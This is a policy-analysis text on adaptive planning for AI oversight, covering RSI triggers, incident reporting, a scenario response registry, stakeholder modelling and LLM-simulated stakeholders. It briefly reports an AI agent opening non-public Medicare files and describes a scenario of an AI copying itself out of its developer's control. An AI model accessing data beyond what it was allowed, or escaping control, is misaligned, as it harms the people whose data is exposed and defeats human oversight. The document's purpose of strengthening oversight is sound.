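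People disagree about whether Anthropic has reached a trigger in its policy. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the trigger as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its systems harder to steal. In August 2026, the company said it did not believe it had reached that point. METR later estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled by October. After that estimate, METR researcher Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

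Both statements could be true, since they refer to different months. But even the October figures don't settle whether the threshold of 2 has been met. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 2. And if progress has doubled but, as METR estimated, AI accounts for only about four-fifths of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to 1.8 times the earlier one. A usable trigger therefore has to state what it measures, whether the best estimate or the top of the range counts, and who decides.

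Incident counts avoid some of these disputes, but officials may learn of an incident late. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 60 per cent in 84 days. A trigger based on incidents needs a legal deadline for reporting them, and officials should add the time it allows to the lead time.

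### Filing plans in advance

Even a timely trigger achieves little if the organisations that must respond do not know how each other will act. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they did not know where the dangerous threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. He argues that AI developers and governments face the same problem and proposes a Scenario Response Registry to reduce it.

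A public authority would run the registry, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. One scenario might describe an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an if-then plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans for gaps and overlaps. It could publish the scenarios but restrict access to the plans, which may contain sensitive information.

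For option D, the registry might show that the ministry expects a cloud provider to cut off a dangerous AI system within an hour, while the provider plans to wait for a court order. Officials could resolve this mismatch before an emergency.

Mengesha recognises that companies have reasons not to take part. Preparation costs each company money, while the benefits are spread across society, so each would like the others to pay. Vague plans also leave a company more room to negotiate with regulators and competitors. Maintaining indicators takes continuing money and staff, and false alarms create pressure to relax the rules. An organisation could also file an impressive plan without the means or intention to carry it out.

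He proposes attaching consequences to the filings. Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met. The bond is the strongest of these incentives, but it works only if someone can prove that the trigger was met. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows how difficult that can be when the company holds the evidence.

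Mengesha answers the objection that nobody could force compliance by arguing that an imperfect arrangement now is better than waiting for a perfect one. A basic registry would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. That is simple enough to try, but he offers no trial showing that it would improve the response to an emergency.

Companies can also withdraw their commitments. Mengesha says developers' safety policies contain firm commitments to halt or withhold AI systems that lack the required safeguards. But in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

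A registry with dated filings would make such a change visible but would not prevent it. Officials could require companies to give notice before withdrawing a pledge, at least as far ahead as officials need to prepare a replacement. If the government needs 18 months to replace a voluntary pledge with a law, it should not plan to rely next on a pledge that a company can drop overnight.

### Automatic controls in public bodies

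Xavier's April 2026 proposal covers triggers within a single public body, such as a ministry, court or regulator. The body would monitor what AI systems can do and classify each use by type of risk, sensitivity of the sector and whether mistakes can be reversed. Certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger stricter access, independent review, more human supervision or suspension. Staff would review the arrangements every three or six months.

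Mengesha's registry would coordinate many organisations, but each would still decide whether to act. Xavier's automatic controls would cut the delay within one organisation without giving it information about others' plans. A government could use both by having each agency file its automatic controls in the registry.

Xavier does not give numerical thresholds, so an agency would have to work out its own from its lead time. The review schedule also needs to match the speed of progress. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 70 per cent between quarterly reviews and almost threefold between six-monthly ones. Officials would need to check the indicators more often than they revise the rules.

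Automatic controls also turn every false alarm into an action. That is acceptable for a step officials can easily reverse, such as requiring a second person to approve an AI system's decisions, but riskier for halting a major training run. Under option D, a trigger could automatically require audits before each release for 90 days, but only a minister could extend the requirement or order a halt. A false alarm would lead to three months of extra audits instead of a permanent change in oversight.

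## Using stakeholder feedback to change the model

The model behind an adaptive plan may need to change along with the policy. People outside the ministry often know about causes, options or harms that its analysts left out. How much this knowledge improves the decision depends on what the analysts let those people change.

### Commenting on results and changing the model

Suppose the ministry from the first example publishes its finding that compulsory audits would prevent £600 million of losses a year and cost £300 million, then asks for comments. A developer replies that its own staff would have found half of the defects that audits would catch. The audit formula has no entry for defects that developers find without auditors, so the ministry can acknowledge the comment without changing its figures.

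In participatory modelling, people with a stake in the decision help to build the model. They can change any of the four XLRM lists: the outside uncertainties, the options, the causal links and the measures of success. In this case the analyst would add a new quantity o, the share of the auditors' catches that developers would have made themselves. The yearly net benefit of audits, in millions of pounds, becomes

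600 × (1 − o) − 300

Audits no longer pay for themselves if o is above 50 per cent, so the developer's objection could reverse the recommendation.

The suggestion to add o could also rest on a misunderstanding. In the formula, 5 per cent of releases have a serious defect, but it is unclear whether this is the rate before or after developers' own tests. If it is the rate afterwards, the formula already excludes the defects developers find, and adding o would subtract them twice. The analysts might never have noticed this ambiguity if they had worked alone.

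The UK's AI scenarios are a small documented example of feedback changing a model's structure. In the 2023 set, a single uncertainty covered both how widely people use AI and how it affects their jobs. After peer review, GO-Science separated the two to avoid confusing them. In the new scores, Augmented Growth and Take-Off both get 4 for adoption, but 2 and 5 respectively for job displacement. A combined score would have hidden this difference, which an official testing a retraining programme needs to see.

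GO-Science also moved constraints on AI development, such as shortages of computing power or data, from the uncertainty about ownership and access to the one about capability, which they affect more directly. It renamed "safety" as "security", although the category still includes whether AI systems stay under human control. Reviewers' comments led to changes in the structure of the scenarios, but GO-Science made the decisions, so this was consultation rather than participatory modelling. The process took few resources, but there is no evidence yet that it improved any policy.

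### Louisiana's coastal plan

A much larger case comes from coastal Louisiana. The Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority's *Louisiana's Comprehensive Master Plan for a Sustainable Coast* (2012) reports that the coast has lost 1,880 square miles of land to open water since the 1930s. The authority expected that, without further action, the coast would lose up to 1,750 more over 50 years and yearly flood damage would rise from $2.4 billion to $23.4 billion by 2061. Fishing, shipping, oil and conservation groups wanted different things from the coast, and earlier plans had achieved little.

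The authority asked RAND to build a planning tool, which Groves, Sharon and Knopman (2012) describe in *Planning Tool to Support Louisiana's Decisionmaking on Coastal Protection and Restoration*. Predictive models first estimated the effects of many possible projects, such as levees and new marshes, in a moderate scenario and a less optimistic one. For a given budget between $20 billion and $100 billion over 50 years, the tool then selected the group of projects that did most to reduce flood damage and build land.

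The tool also reported effects that particular groups cared about, including shrimp and oyster habitat, navigation, cultural heritage and the distribution of flood risk between richer and poorer people. Analysts could force a project into the plan, keep one out, or set a limit on an outcome. For instance, if shrimpers wanted to exclude a project that would send river water into their fishing grounds, the analysts could run the tool with and without the project and show everyone how much less land there would be if it were excluded.

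A 33-person team from government, business, research and voluntary organisations advised on the plan, along with focus groups from the fishing, shipping, and oil and gas industries. The authority published a draft in January 2012 and took comments for six weeks. According to Restore the Mississippi River Delta's *Final draft of the 2012 Coastal Master Plan approved by CPRA* (2012), the authority received more than 2,000 comments, and its chairman said staff had read, considered and answered every one.

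The result was a 50-year, $50 billion plan, which the state legislature passed unanimously in May 2012. *Taking a Comprehensive Planning Approach to Address Coastal Vulnerabilities* (Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, 2013) calls it the first comprehensive strategy for the coast to win broad support from the public and the agencies involved. *Decision Support in a Changing and Contentious World* (Groves) attributes this partly to the authority using the tool's results to help people discuss the alternatives, rather than using it to choose the best strategy.

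These accounts come from the tool's developers and the agency that commissioned it, and nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the tool. The unanimous vote also doesn't show that the model was right. Groves and colleagues themselves warned that the tool might miss combined effects of projects, and recommended testing the plan in more scenarios. The politics were also easier than they would be for AI oversight, because a $50 billion building programme offers something to many groups, while compulsory audits put most of their costs on a few companies.

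The Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority has since changed both the tool and the people it consults. For the 2017 plan, it had five focus groups, including one for communities and one for landowners. The authority's *working together* explains that at least one member of the main advisory team supported each group and that the team heard the results. For the 2023 plan, the authority (2023) expected advisers to gather ideas from citizens who shared their interests and report back on how the team had discussed those ideas. Its *Planning Tool Methods and Results* (2023) lists two important changes to the tool: it now considers equity when selecting projects, and it looks for a set of projects that performs well across the scenarios.

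### Residents who helped to build the models

Even after the 2012 vote, many residents around Breton Sound, an estuary south-east of New Orleans, felt that state planners ignored their knowledge. Some opposed a plan to divert water and sediment from the Mississippi into the estuary because the fresh water could drive out the fish and oysters they depended on. In 2018, scientists from the Water Institute, a Louisiana research organisation, tried building models with residents.

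The scientists asked at boat launches, seafood plants and local boards who knew the estuary best, and invited people whose names kept coming up. About ten residents took part, including commercial fishermen, a marina owner and a forester. The scientists paid them and asked them to speak for themselves rather than for an organisation. The group met over eight months, mostly in private so that members could work rather than make speeches.

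Residents and scientists worked in small groups to mark possible projects on a map that showed little except land, water and place names. For each project, they wrote down its goal, the model output that would show whether it met that goal, and the conditions to test it under, such as a hurricane or faster sea-level rise. They proposed 21 projects. One lay outside the area the models covered, and merging duplicates left 16. The scientists screened many of these with a fast, coarse model and used a slow, detailed one only for questions the fast one could not answer.

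The results showed that restoring old ridges of land, the residents' favourite proposal, lowered storm surges in some places but raised them in others by trapping water. The scientists also adjusted the models in response to the group's feedback, according to The Water Institute's *Louisiana Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority and the Baton Rouge Area Foundation*.

Ten members answered a survey at the end, saying that the others had listened to them and that they had learned from the work. They gave their lowest rating to how far the final models differed from the state's own, and one wanted more changes to the default conditions. The residents had chosen the projects and scenarios, but the scientists had brought most of the equations with them. The survey had no comparison group, and people who stayed for eight months are likely to think better of the process than those who dropped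 out or never joined. It is fair evidence that the process built trust among its members but weak evidence that it produced better models.

### Applying the method to an oversight model

A ministry deciding on audits would first need to invite people who see different parts of the problem. Developers know how they test their AI systems, auditors know what information companies hide from them, and hospitals or banks know how a delayed release hurts them. The ministry should also invite people who work with victims of fraud and other harms.

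The group can then draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities rise and fall together, and a minus sign means one falls when the other rises. For example, more audits lead to fewer incidents (minus), more incidents lead to more public pressure (plus), and more pressure leads to more money for audits (plus). These arrows form a loop with an odd number of minus signs, so the loop works against any change. When audits reduce incidents, public pressure fades and the audit budget shrinks. The audit formula cannot represent this loop because its catch rate is fixed.

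A diagram shows which causes matter but not how much, so the analyst has to turn each important arrow into an equation with units and a delay. This is also the stage at which an analyst can quietly drop an arrow that is hard to measure. A public log of comments makes that harder to do. Here is what one might look like, with invented figures. Audits bring a net benefit of £300 million a year before any changes:

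| Comment | Change tested | Net benefit of audits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer says its staff would find half the defects anyway | Overlap from 0 to 100% | £300m to −£300m | Build a rival model |
| An auditor says companies that pick their own auditors get gentler audits | Catch rate falls from 60% to 40% | £100m | Widen the range |
| A hospital says the cost of delay leaves out patients | Cost rises by £200m | £100m | Add to the measures of success |
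| A citizen says the fees leave out travel | Cost rises by £5m | £295m | Correct the figure |

Analysts can save effort by testing an extreme version of each comment first. If it cannot change the preferred option, they can record the result and move on. They also need to test comments together. Audits are still worthwhile when the model includes either gentle audits or harm to patients, but including both produces a loss of £100 million a year.

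When a comment corrects a number or a definition, the analyst should update the existing model. When stakeholders dispute a cause that could change the choice, the analyst should build a rival model and run it alongside the first. Ten disputed causes, each either present or absent, give 1,024 versions of the model. A computer can run them all, but the group should discuss only the few that lead to different choices.

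The ministry also has to decide in advance when to stop taking comments. A sensible approach is to stop when a full round no longer changes the preferred option, or on a fixed date if that comes first. Without a fixed date, companies that dislike a rule could delay it by raising new objections. Delay matters particularly for AI because time horizons that double every four months would quadruple during a process as long as the one at Breton Sound. The ministry could hold one short round before its first decision and reopen the model at each later review.

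### When developers hold the evidence

Independent scientists could measure Louisiana's coast, but much of the evidence about frontier AI belongs to the companies that the government wants to oversee. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, cite earlier research showing that technology companies or specialist auditors carry out most risk assessments, largely without public input. They also say the EU's AI Act gives developers power over what counts as success because it does not specify which safeguards are adequate.

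A developer can influence a model without lying. In the audit example, developers gain if the ministry believes that the overlap is above 50 per cent. One might truthfully report that its staff found 80 per cent of all defects before the auditors did, but omit that they found only 20 per cent of the serious ones, which is the figure that belongs in the formula.

Contributors should therefore declare their employer, funding and financial interest in each option. The analyst can then rerun the model without the figures from people who stand to gain, although the declarations do not correct any bias in those figures. If the preferred option changes, the ministry needs independent evidence for the figures that were removed.

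Audits could supply some of that evidence. Before the auditors arrived, each developer would deposit a sealed list of the defects it had found and begun to fix. Comparing that list with the auditors' findings would show how many serious defects both had found. A one-year trial with a few companies might settle the matter better than another round of comments, though nobody has tried this with frontier AI.

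Developers should have a strong say on facts about their own systems, but no special authority over how much risk the public should bear, which is a reason to have one panel for facts and another for values. The 2012 Louisiana plan is a useful precedent. It lists the stakeholder team and the industry focus groups separately from a science and engineering board and several technical committees, one of which advised on the planning tool. The separation was incomplete, as at least two members of the stakeholder team also appear among the scientific advisers or modellers. It can never be perfect, because choosing which harms to model is partly a judgement about values. Still, the minister should receive a company's estimate of a catch rate separately from its opinion on acceptable delay.

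The Louisiana authority's promise to answer every comment is also worth copying, but replies should also state whether the comment changed the model and, if not, whether that was because the evidence contradicted it, it made no difference to the choice, or it fell outside the decision. Analysts should count each argument once, however many letters contain it, because a company has the resources to send the same argument many times.

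Some evidence must stay secret, such as a method for making a weapon or an unrepaired flaw in widely used software. The ministry could publish the model and the switching value, and let a small panel with security clearance see the evidence. The panel would report only which side of the switching value the evidence supports and how confident its members are. Outsiders could check the rest of the reasoning but would have to trust the panel on that point, so its members should have no financial interest in the answer.

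The people whom AI might harm are also harder to find than the stakeholders at Breton Sound, whom scientists could meet at the boat launches. A voter who believes a fabricated news story may never know that an AI system wrote it, and people in other countries have no vote on the government's choice. A ministry could choose citizens at random and add organisations that handle complaints about fraud or discrimination. It could also ask members to report back to their groups, as Louisiana does, though that works only for members who have a recognisable group.

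If the parties still disagree, the analyst should keep the rival models and show the minister the results of each. In the audit example, a minister who saw both results would know that the decision depends on one unknown number, and could order the trial before committing to a permanent regime.

### Whether simulated people can stand in for real ones

Involving real participants is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using LLMs to imitate them. Two 2026 papers go beyond the simulated experts described earlier by simulating the public's reactions to AI policies and the behaviour of the organisations those policies affect.

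Barnett and colleagues looked at three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had already suggested measures against each, such as requiring news publishers to disclose any use of AI. There were 31 measures for political manipulation alone, which can be combined in just over two billion ways.

The researchers scored a combination with the formula

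F = αM − βC + γD

M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost and D is how much the public wants the measures. The Greek letters are weights that a policymaker can change. D comes from ratings by real people, and the four authors estimated C themselves. For M, an LLM rewrote three short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force, and an LLM rated how severe and widespread the harm was before and after. A genetic algorithm then searched for good combinations of measures. It starts with random combinations, mixes the best performers, makes a few random changes and repeats.

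With equal weights, the method usually chose only one or two measures, and the severity of the harm fell by an average of 1.28 points on a five-point scale. When only harm mattered, it chose 11 measures on average, and severity fell by 1.76 points. In runs that ignored cost, two-thirds of the chosen sets included at least one measure that the authors had judged legally or technically impossible.

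The preference for short lists comes partly from the formula, which adds up the costs of the measures but averages their popularity. Disclosure by news publishers has a cost of 1 and a popularity score of 19.74, and teaching digital literacy in schools has a cost of 3 and a score of 18.04. Adding the second measure to the first raises the cost from 1 to 4 and lowers the average popularity to 18.89, even though the public strongly supports both. A participant who could change the formula might ask for it to add up the popularity scores as well.

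One measure also achieved nearly three-quarters of the improvement that 11 measures did. The first measure may provide most of the benefit, or an LLM that has to rewrite a story with a policy in force may tend to write a happier story, whatever the policy is. An analyst could check by including a policy that should have no effect.

To test the simulated ratings, the researchers had 109 people in the United States rate 18 stories. The LLM's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for how many people the harm affects and 0.62 for plausibility. This is good agreement with the average, but in a larger set of stories, each rated by six or seven people, the raters hardly agreed with one another (a reliability of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). A simulated average can therefore leave out minority views, which a participatory process is meant to find.

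The ratings also measure how harmful a story seems, and no one has compared them with what happens when a government adopts the policy. Barnett and colleagues call their method a proof of concept, and no policymaker has tested it yet. They reject simulated opinion as baseline data and want real people to propose the measures and supply the ratings that guide the LLM. Within those limits, the method is a cheap way to shorten a long list. Each run costs $60 to $180 and takes a couple of days.

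*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested simulations against the historical record. Too few studies do this. The paper cites a review of 35 studies that used LLMs to simulate people, 15 of which judged their results only by whether they looked plausible.

Their benchmark covers 1,233 laws, bills and other policies. An LLM is given what was known before a decision and predicts whether the measure will pass, which of 34 kinds of organisation or group it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them. The researchers compared a single LLM call that considers everyone at once with separate simulated actors, each reasoning from its own position. They tested on policies from 2024 onwards, and their main LLM finished training in 2021, so its training data could not have included the outcomes.

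The single call scored 0.77 out of a perfect 1 for predicting help or harm. Separate actors scored 0.65, and three rounds of discussion between them raised this only to 0.70. The single call was also better at identifying who would be affected, but scored only 0.39. Separate actors claimed too often that a policy affected them. Training a small LLM on records of what organisations had done in past cases raised the score on that task to 0.62, which was a bigger improvement than discussion produced.

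The predictions of whether a measure would pass look better than they are. The LLM scored 0.80 from the measure's text, but a simple rule based only on the measure's jurisdiction scored 0.86. Adding earlier political events raised the LLM's score to 0.89. Le and colleagues found only three failed measures recent enough that newer LLMs could not have seen the result. They have set aside 68 predictions about pending measures to score after the current US Congress ends in January 2027.

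The simulated negotiations are even more fragile. In one exercise, 13 actors responded to the 2022 US export controls on advanced chips. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the researchers told each actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. An official using such a simulation to judge whether rivals would cooperate on AI oversight could get either answer by changing one instruction.

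Le and colleagues built their actors from public records, which cover lobbying and lawsuits better than private negotiation. A simulated developer would therefore repeat what the company says in public. But the ministry needs to know what the company has not disclosed, such as how many serious defects its staff find.

Before the first meeting, a ministry could still use simulated actors to list possible objections and groups it has forgotten to invite. It should mark those entries in the log as simulated and not count any of them as a stakeholder's view until a real person has agreed with it.

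## Balancing transparency, usability and robustness

A model usually grows as people comment on it. The audit formula started with four quantities, and stakeholders then wanted to add the defects that developers themselves find, the independence of auditors and the harm to patients from delay. Each addition could improve the advice, but it also gives officials more to read and reviewers more to check.

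### What each aim lets people do

A decision tool is transparent if an outsider can reproduce its advice. It is usable if an official can draw the right conclusion from it in the time available. It is robust if its advice survives errors, changed assumptions and attempts to game it.

A ministry can test its tool against each of these definitions. The tool is transparent only if an outsider can get its code to run, so publishing all 40,000 lines without documentation may not be enough. If a minister spends ten minutes with the dashboard and comes away with the wrong idea, it is not usable, however attractive it looks.

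A tool that isn't robust can still recommend a robust option. For example, yearly audits might do acceptably well in every future even if the tool that recommended them contains a serious mistake.

### How the aims conflict

Adding options, futures or models makes a tool's results harder to read. When RAND tested nine versions of the Californian water agency's plan in 200 futures, it had 1,800 results to present. Adding two rival models of the water supply would have raised that to 5,400. An ensemble is often more reliable than a single model, as the epidemic forecasts showed, but an analyst has to condense its results before an official can use them.

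*Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) reproduces a chart in which RAND summarized its results with nine bars. Each bar gives the number of futures in which a plan would cost more than $3.75 billion. An official can read the chart in seconds, but it does not show how RAND chose the cost limit and the futures, or how far a plan exceeds the limit. On such a chart, a plan that cost $3.8 billion in 30 futures would look worse than one that cost $6 billion in 25.

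*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes a more serious case of a summary that hid its weaknesses. The 2004 Butler Review examined the intelligence on Iraq's weapons that UK ministers received before the 2003 war, and found that several key judgements did not properly reflect the limits of that intelligence. The government later appointed a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets common standards for analysts, including fixed wording for probabilities.

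Publishing a model lets outsiders find such weaknesses. In March 2020 the UK government relied partly on CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London. After Imperial released a tidied version of the code, programmers criticised it harshly, but Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge scientist, ran it and closely reproduced the published results. Edeling and colleagues later tested the model's 940 inputs and found that 19 of them mattered most. The model could amplify uncertainty about those inputs by up to 300 per cent. Outsiders needed the code to show that CovidSim was reproducible but very sensitive to its assumptions.

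Unlike a virus, an AI company can study a decision-support model and change its behaviour in response. Suppose an authority can audit four of the ten releases in a year and publishes the formula it uses to rank them by risk. A developer that runs the formula and finds its release ranked fifth knows that the release will not be audited. It can then save £20 million by leaving a serious defect unfixed, without risking the £100 million fine it would face if auditors found the defect.

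The authority could instead publish the formula and choose the four releases by lottery. Each release would have a 40 per cent chance of an audit, and auditors catch 60 per cent of defects, so the expected fine would be 0.4 × 0.6 × £100 million, or £24 million. Fixing the defect would then be cheaper. The authority could give riskier releases more tickets, and outsiders could still check the rules and the draw.

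Randomization is less useful for a trigger that changes the law, because companies and officials both need to know the threshold. If a company can see that its next test result would set off stricter rules, it may delay the test. To prevent this, the authority needs a fixed timetable for testing or the right to run the test itself.

### One shared model or several

Free software such as the EMA Workbench already helps analysts simulate thousands of futures and find the conditions in which an option fails. Somebody could use it to build one open model of AI governance, which ministries and think tanks would adapt to their needs. This would save a lot of work, but organisations that start from the same model would tend to make the same mistakes.

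Suppose five organisations check a proposed law for a serious flaw, and one warning would be enough to stop it. If each uses its own model, each model has a 20 per cent chance of missing the flaw, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 3,125. If they all share one such model, the chance is 1 in 5.

The comparison overstates the risk of sharing a model, because five organisations would be checking the same code. If each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the model's error, the chance that the flaw gets through falls to about 1 in 30. Separate teams would also have smaller budgets. If that made each of their models miss the flaw half the time, the chance that all five missed it would be 1 in 32, about the same as with the shared model. Whether to share therefore depends on how much worse each organisation's model would be if the organisation built it alone.

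A shared open model would also help companies anticipate their critics. A company could run the model, work out what a think tank would recommend after a particular event, and reach the relevant officials first. Keeping the model private would make this harder, but would prevent outsiders from checking the model.

The organisations could share the parts that take the most work to produce, such as data, file formats and test cases, while each builds its own causal links. The COVID-19 forecast hubs did something similar by using a common format for forecasts from many separate models. Each organisation could then publish its model for others to check while keeping its lobbying and negotiation plans private.

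### How water managers read uncertainty

*Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) describes four workshops that RAND ran to find out how a Californian water agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community representatives would respond to uncertainty about the climate. Participants answered surveys during the sessions.

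The first three workshops compared three ways of presenting the problem. One used four traditional scenarios, which combined two possible climates with success or failure in meeting the agency's recycling and groundwater goals. Another used probabilistic forecasts. The third used scenario discovery, which identified a combination of three conditions that accounted for 70 per cent of the futures in which the plan cost too much.

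Lempert gives the participants' ratings for two of the three:

| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

Lempert concludes that scenario discovery is more useful but harder to understand. The gain in usefulness is modest, since the two forms tied on how to improve the plan, while the difference in ease of explanation is the largest in the table. A ministry that uses scenario discovery should expect to spend time explaining the results.

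Participants in the fourth workshop compared two charts of the same results. A scatter plot showed each future as a point, with the cost of supplying water on one axis and the cost of shortages on the other. A histogram showed how many futures fell at each level of total cost. Participants preferred the scatter plot, which contains more information because it separates the two costs.

After that workshop, 75 per cent of participants thought the agency's planners were better able to manage climate change than they had previously believed. But 40 per cent now thought a bad outcome was more likely, although the analysis had not assigned probabilities to the 200 futures. Some may have learned about the climate from the discussion, but others may have read 120 failures in 200 futures as a 60 per cent risk. A designer can check for this mistake by asking users how likely failure is and seeing whether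 they recognise that the chart does not show it.

The ratings are only suggestive because RAND both developed the method and ran the workshops, which involved a single agency. Lempert himself concluded that the method needed more work before policymakers could easily understand it.

### Trust, probabilities and sliders

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear the public will trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People read facts about subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw the statement noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words rather than a numerical range.

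This is good evidence for printing a range beside an estimate. It is less informative about a model's recommendation, which depends on many more judgements than a single fact does. The participants were also members of the public rather than officials with a decision to make.

The UK's 2009 climate projections gave a range of possible changes in temperature and rainfall, with the probability of each. Tang and Dessai studied specialists who used the projections to plan for climate change, and found that presenting them as probabilities made the science more credible but less relevant to decisions. A planner choosing the size of a drain, for example, must still decide which point on the probability curve to design for.

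En-ROADS, a climate simulator from Climate Interactive and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is much easier to use. A user moves sliders for policies such as a carbon price and immediately sees the effect on global temperature in 2100. Rooney-Varga and colleagues used a focus group and surveys before and after play to evaluate a role-playing game based on En-ROADS. Participants learned more about the scale of the emissions cuts needed and became more engaged with the problem.

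The evaluation had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the simulator's effect from the role play's. It also measured learning and engagement, not the quality of decisions. En-ROADS lets users change many assumptions as well as policies, but only within a single model. An AI ministry that copied the design would need to add a way to switch between rival models, because sliders alone would show only parameter uncertainty.

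### Evidence from officials

Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute studied how senior UK officials respond to intelligence that analysts produced with the help of AI. The government's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government responded to a fictional threat to an election using made-up results from an AI classifier.

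The officials examined these results much more closely than they usually examine intelligence. A minority asked for details such as how the developers had trained the AI system. Others were less confident interpreting technical information, and one knew too little about AI to feel able to make a decision. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which shut the rest out of parts of it. A presentation that satisfied the experts could therefore have left other decision-makers with less influence, even though everyone had the same information.

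Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered approach, in which the main assessment makes sense to someone without technical training and further detail is available on request. They also suggest short, optional expert briefings just before important decisions. The officials wanted such briefings and thought an expert in the room was essential.

The exercise did not compare a layered report with any other kind, so the recommendation is a reasonable but untested inference from what went wrong. The officials also knew that researchers were watching them. They were judging intelligence from an AI system, not a model of policy options, although in both cases a busy person is expected to act on someone else's calculation.

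Nesta, a UK innovation charity, has tried out Policy Atlas, a tool that uses AI to find and summarise research, with officials working on real policy questions. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes a year of work that began with interviews and demonstrations in summer 2025. Pilots followed in late 2025 and 2026 with 40 people at England's health department and 10 at the Cabinet Office. Nesta collected usage data and comments, and briefly interviewed people who had completed real tasks.

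Users said the tool helped them find evidence and compare what other countries had done. One research officer at the health department said it had saved a lot of time on a quick request, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. If that is typical, faster software will not much reduce the time needed to judge a complicated policy model. A ministry should still allow an adviser an afternoon to question the result.

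These are the developers' own findings, and Policy Atlas and Kanders describe no comparison group. The interviews also covered only people who finished a task, not those who gave up. In a stronger test, officials would answer similar questions with and without the tool, and independent reviewers would compare the time taken and the quality of the advice.

### Answers or exploration

Former officials told Nesta that they wanted a clear overall finding they could put straight into a briefing. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, argues that this kind of demand can lead people to misuse policy simulations in which LLMs play those affected by a policy, like the simulated actors described earlier.

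In older simulations of this kind, individuals follow simple rules that the user can see and change. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is the best-known example. Users can vary how strongly residents prefer neighbours like themselves, run the model many times and map the conditions under which neighbourhoods divide. They find that even a mild preference can be enough to divide a neighbourhood.

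With LLMs, the user describes a situation and receives a reply in words. Chen argues that this encourages people to judge each reply on its own instead of comparing many runs. They expect the simulation to tell them what will happen, and greater accuracy will not solve this problem because many policy questions have answers that no one can know in advance. She wants designers to support exploration, so that users treat differences between runs as information about the problem rather than a sign that the simulation is unreliable.

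In the simulated negotiations over chip export controls described earlier, a single instruction determined whether rivals joined the same coalitions. An official could learn that only by comparing runs with and without the instruction.

Chen supports her case with research by Stadler and colleagues, which found that people reason less deeply when they get answers from an LLM, even when the answers are accurate. She calls this indirect support, and her paper reports no experiment with policymakers. She also accepts that exploration can produce false confidence as easily as insight.

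She proposes judging a simulation by whether it raises considerations the user had not expected, and whether changing the conditions produces meaningfully different results. A simulation that responded at random could seem to pass this test, so designers need to check a simulation's behaviour against real cases where they can, as the researchers who tested LLMs on past legislation did.

An exploratory tool suits a ministry that has months to choose an oversight regime. A minister who must decide within days whether to halt a release needs to see a recommendation and its main weakness. The same tool can serve both if it presents the recommendation and its weakness first, with the exploratory analysis available underneath.

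### A layered design

The first layer is a single page. For option D, which starts with yearly audits and switches to stricter rules if a trigger fires, it might contain the following, using the earlier invented figures:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Adopt D |
| Cost in slow, steady and fast progress | D: £6bn, £8bn, £20bn. Yearly audits alone (B): £5bn, £7bn, £30bn |
| What would reverse it | B is cheaper on average if fast progress has less than a 9 per cent chance, or if it has a 20 per cent chance and the trigger works less than about 45 per cent of the time |
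| Main disagreement | Specialist forecasters give a median chance of 20 per cent, generalists 8 per cent |
| Main omission | Developers may move abroad to avoid the rules |
| Responsibility | Name of the owner and the date the advice expires |

The third row matters most. A minister who reads the conditions as well as the recommendation can ask the analysts whether the trigger is reliable, rather than having to accept or reject the recommendation whole.

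Analysts have to condense a lot of information to fit it on one page. Hughes and colleagues suggest reducing the technical measures of an AI system's performance to two ratings, accuracy and consistency, and then to one confidence rating. A single rating is quick to read, but an official cannot tell from it whether the problem is poor data or disagreement between experts, which need different responses. The page should therefore also give the main reason for doubt.

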